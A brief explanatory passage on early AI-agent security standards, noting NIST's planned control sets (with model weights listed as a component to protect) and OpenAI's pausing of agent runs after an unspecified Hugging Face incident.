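Standards for securing AI agents are at an early stage. NIST is preparing sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent AI systems, and its list of components to protect includes model weights. Meanwhile, developers have to decide case by case what an agent may access. The runs that OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face incident involved such agents, since the models could execute code or use tools without a person taking each step.
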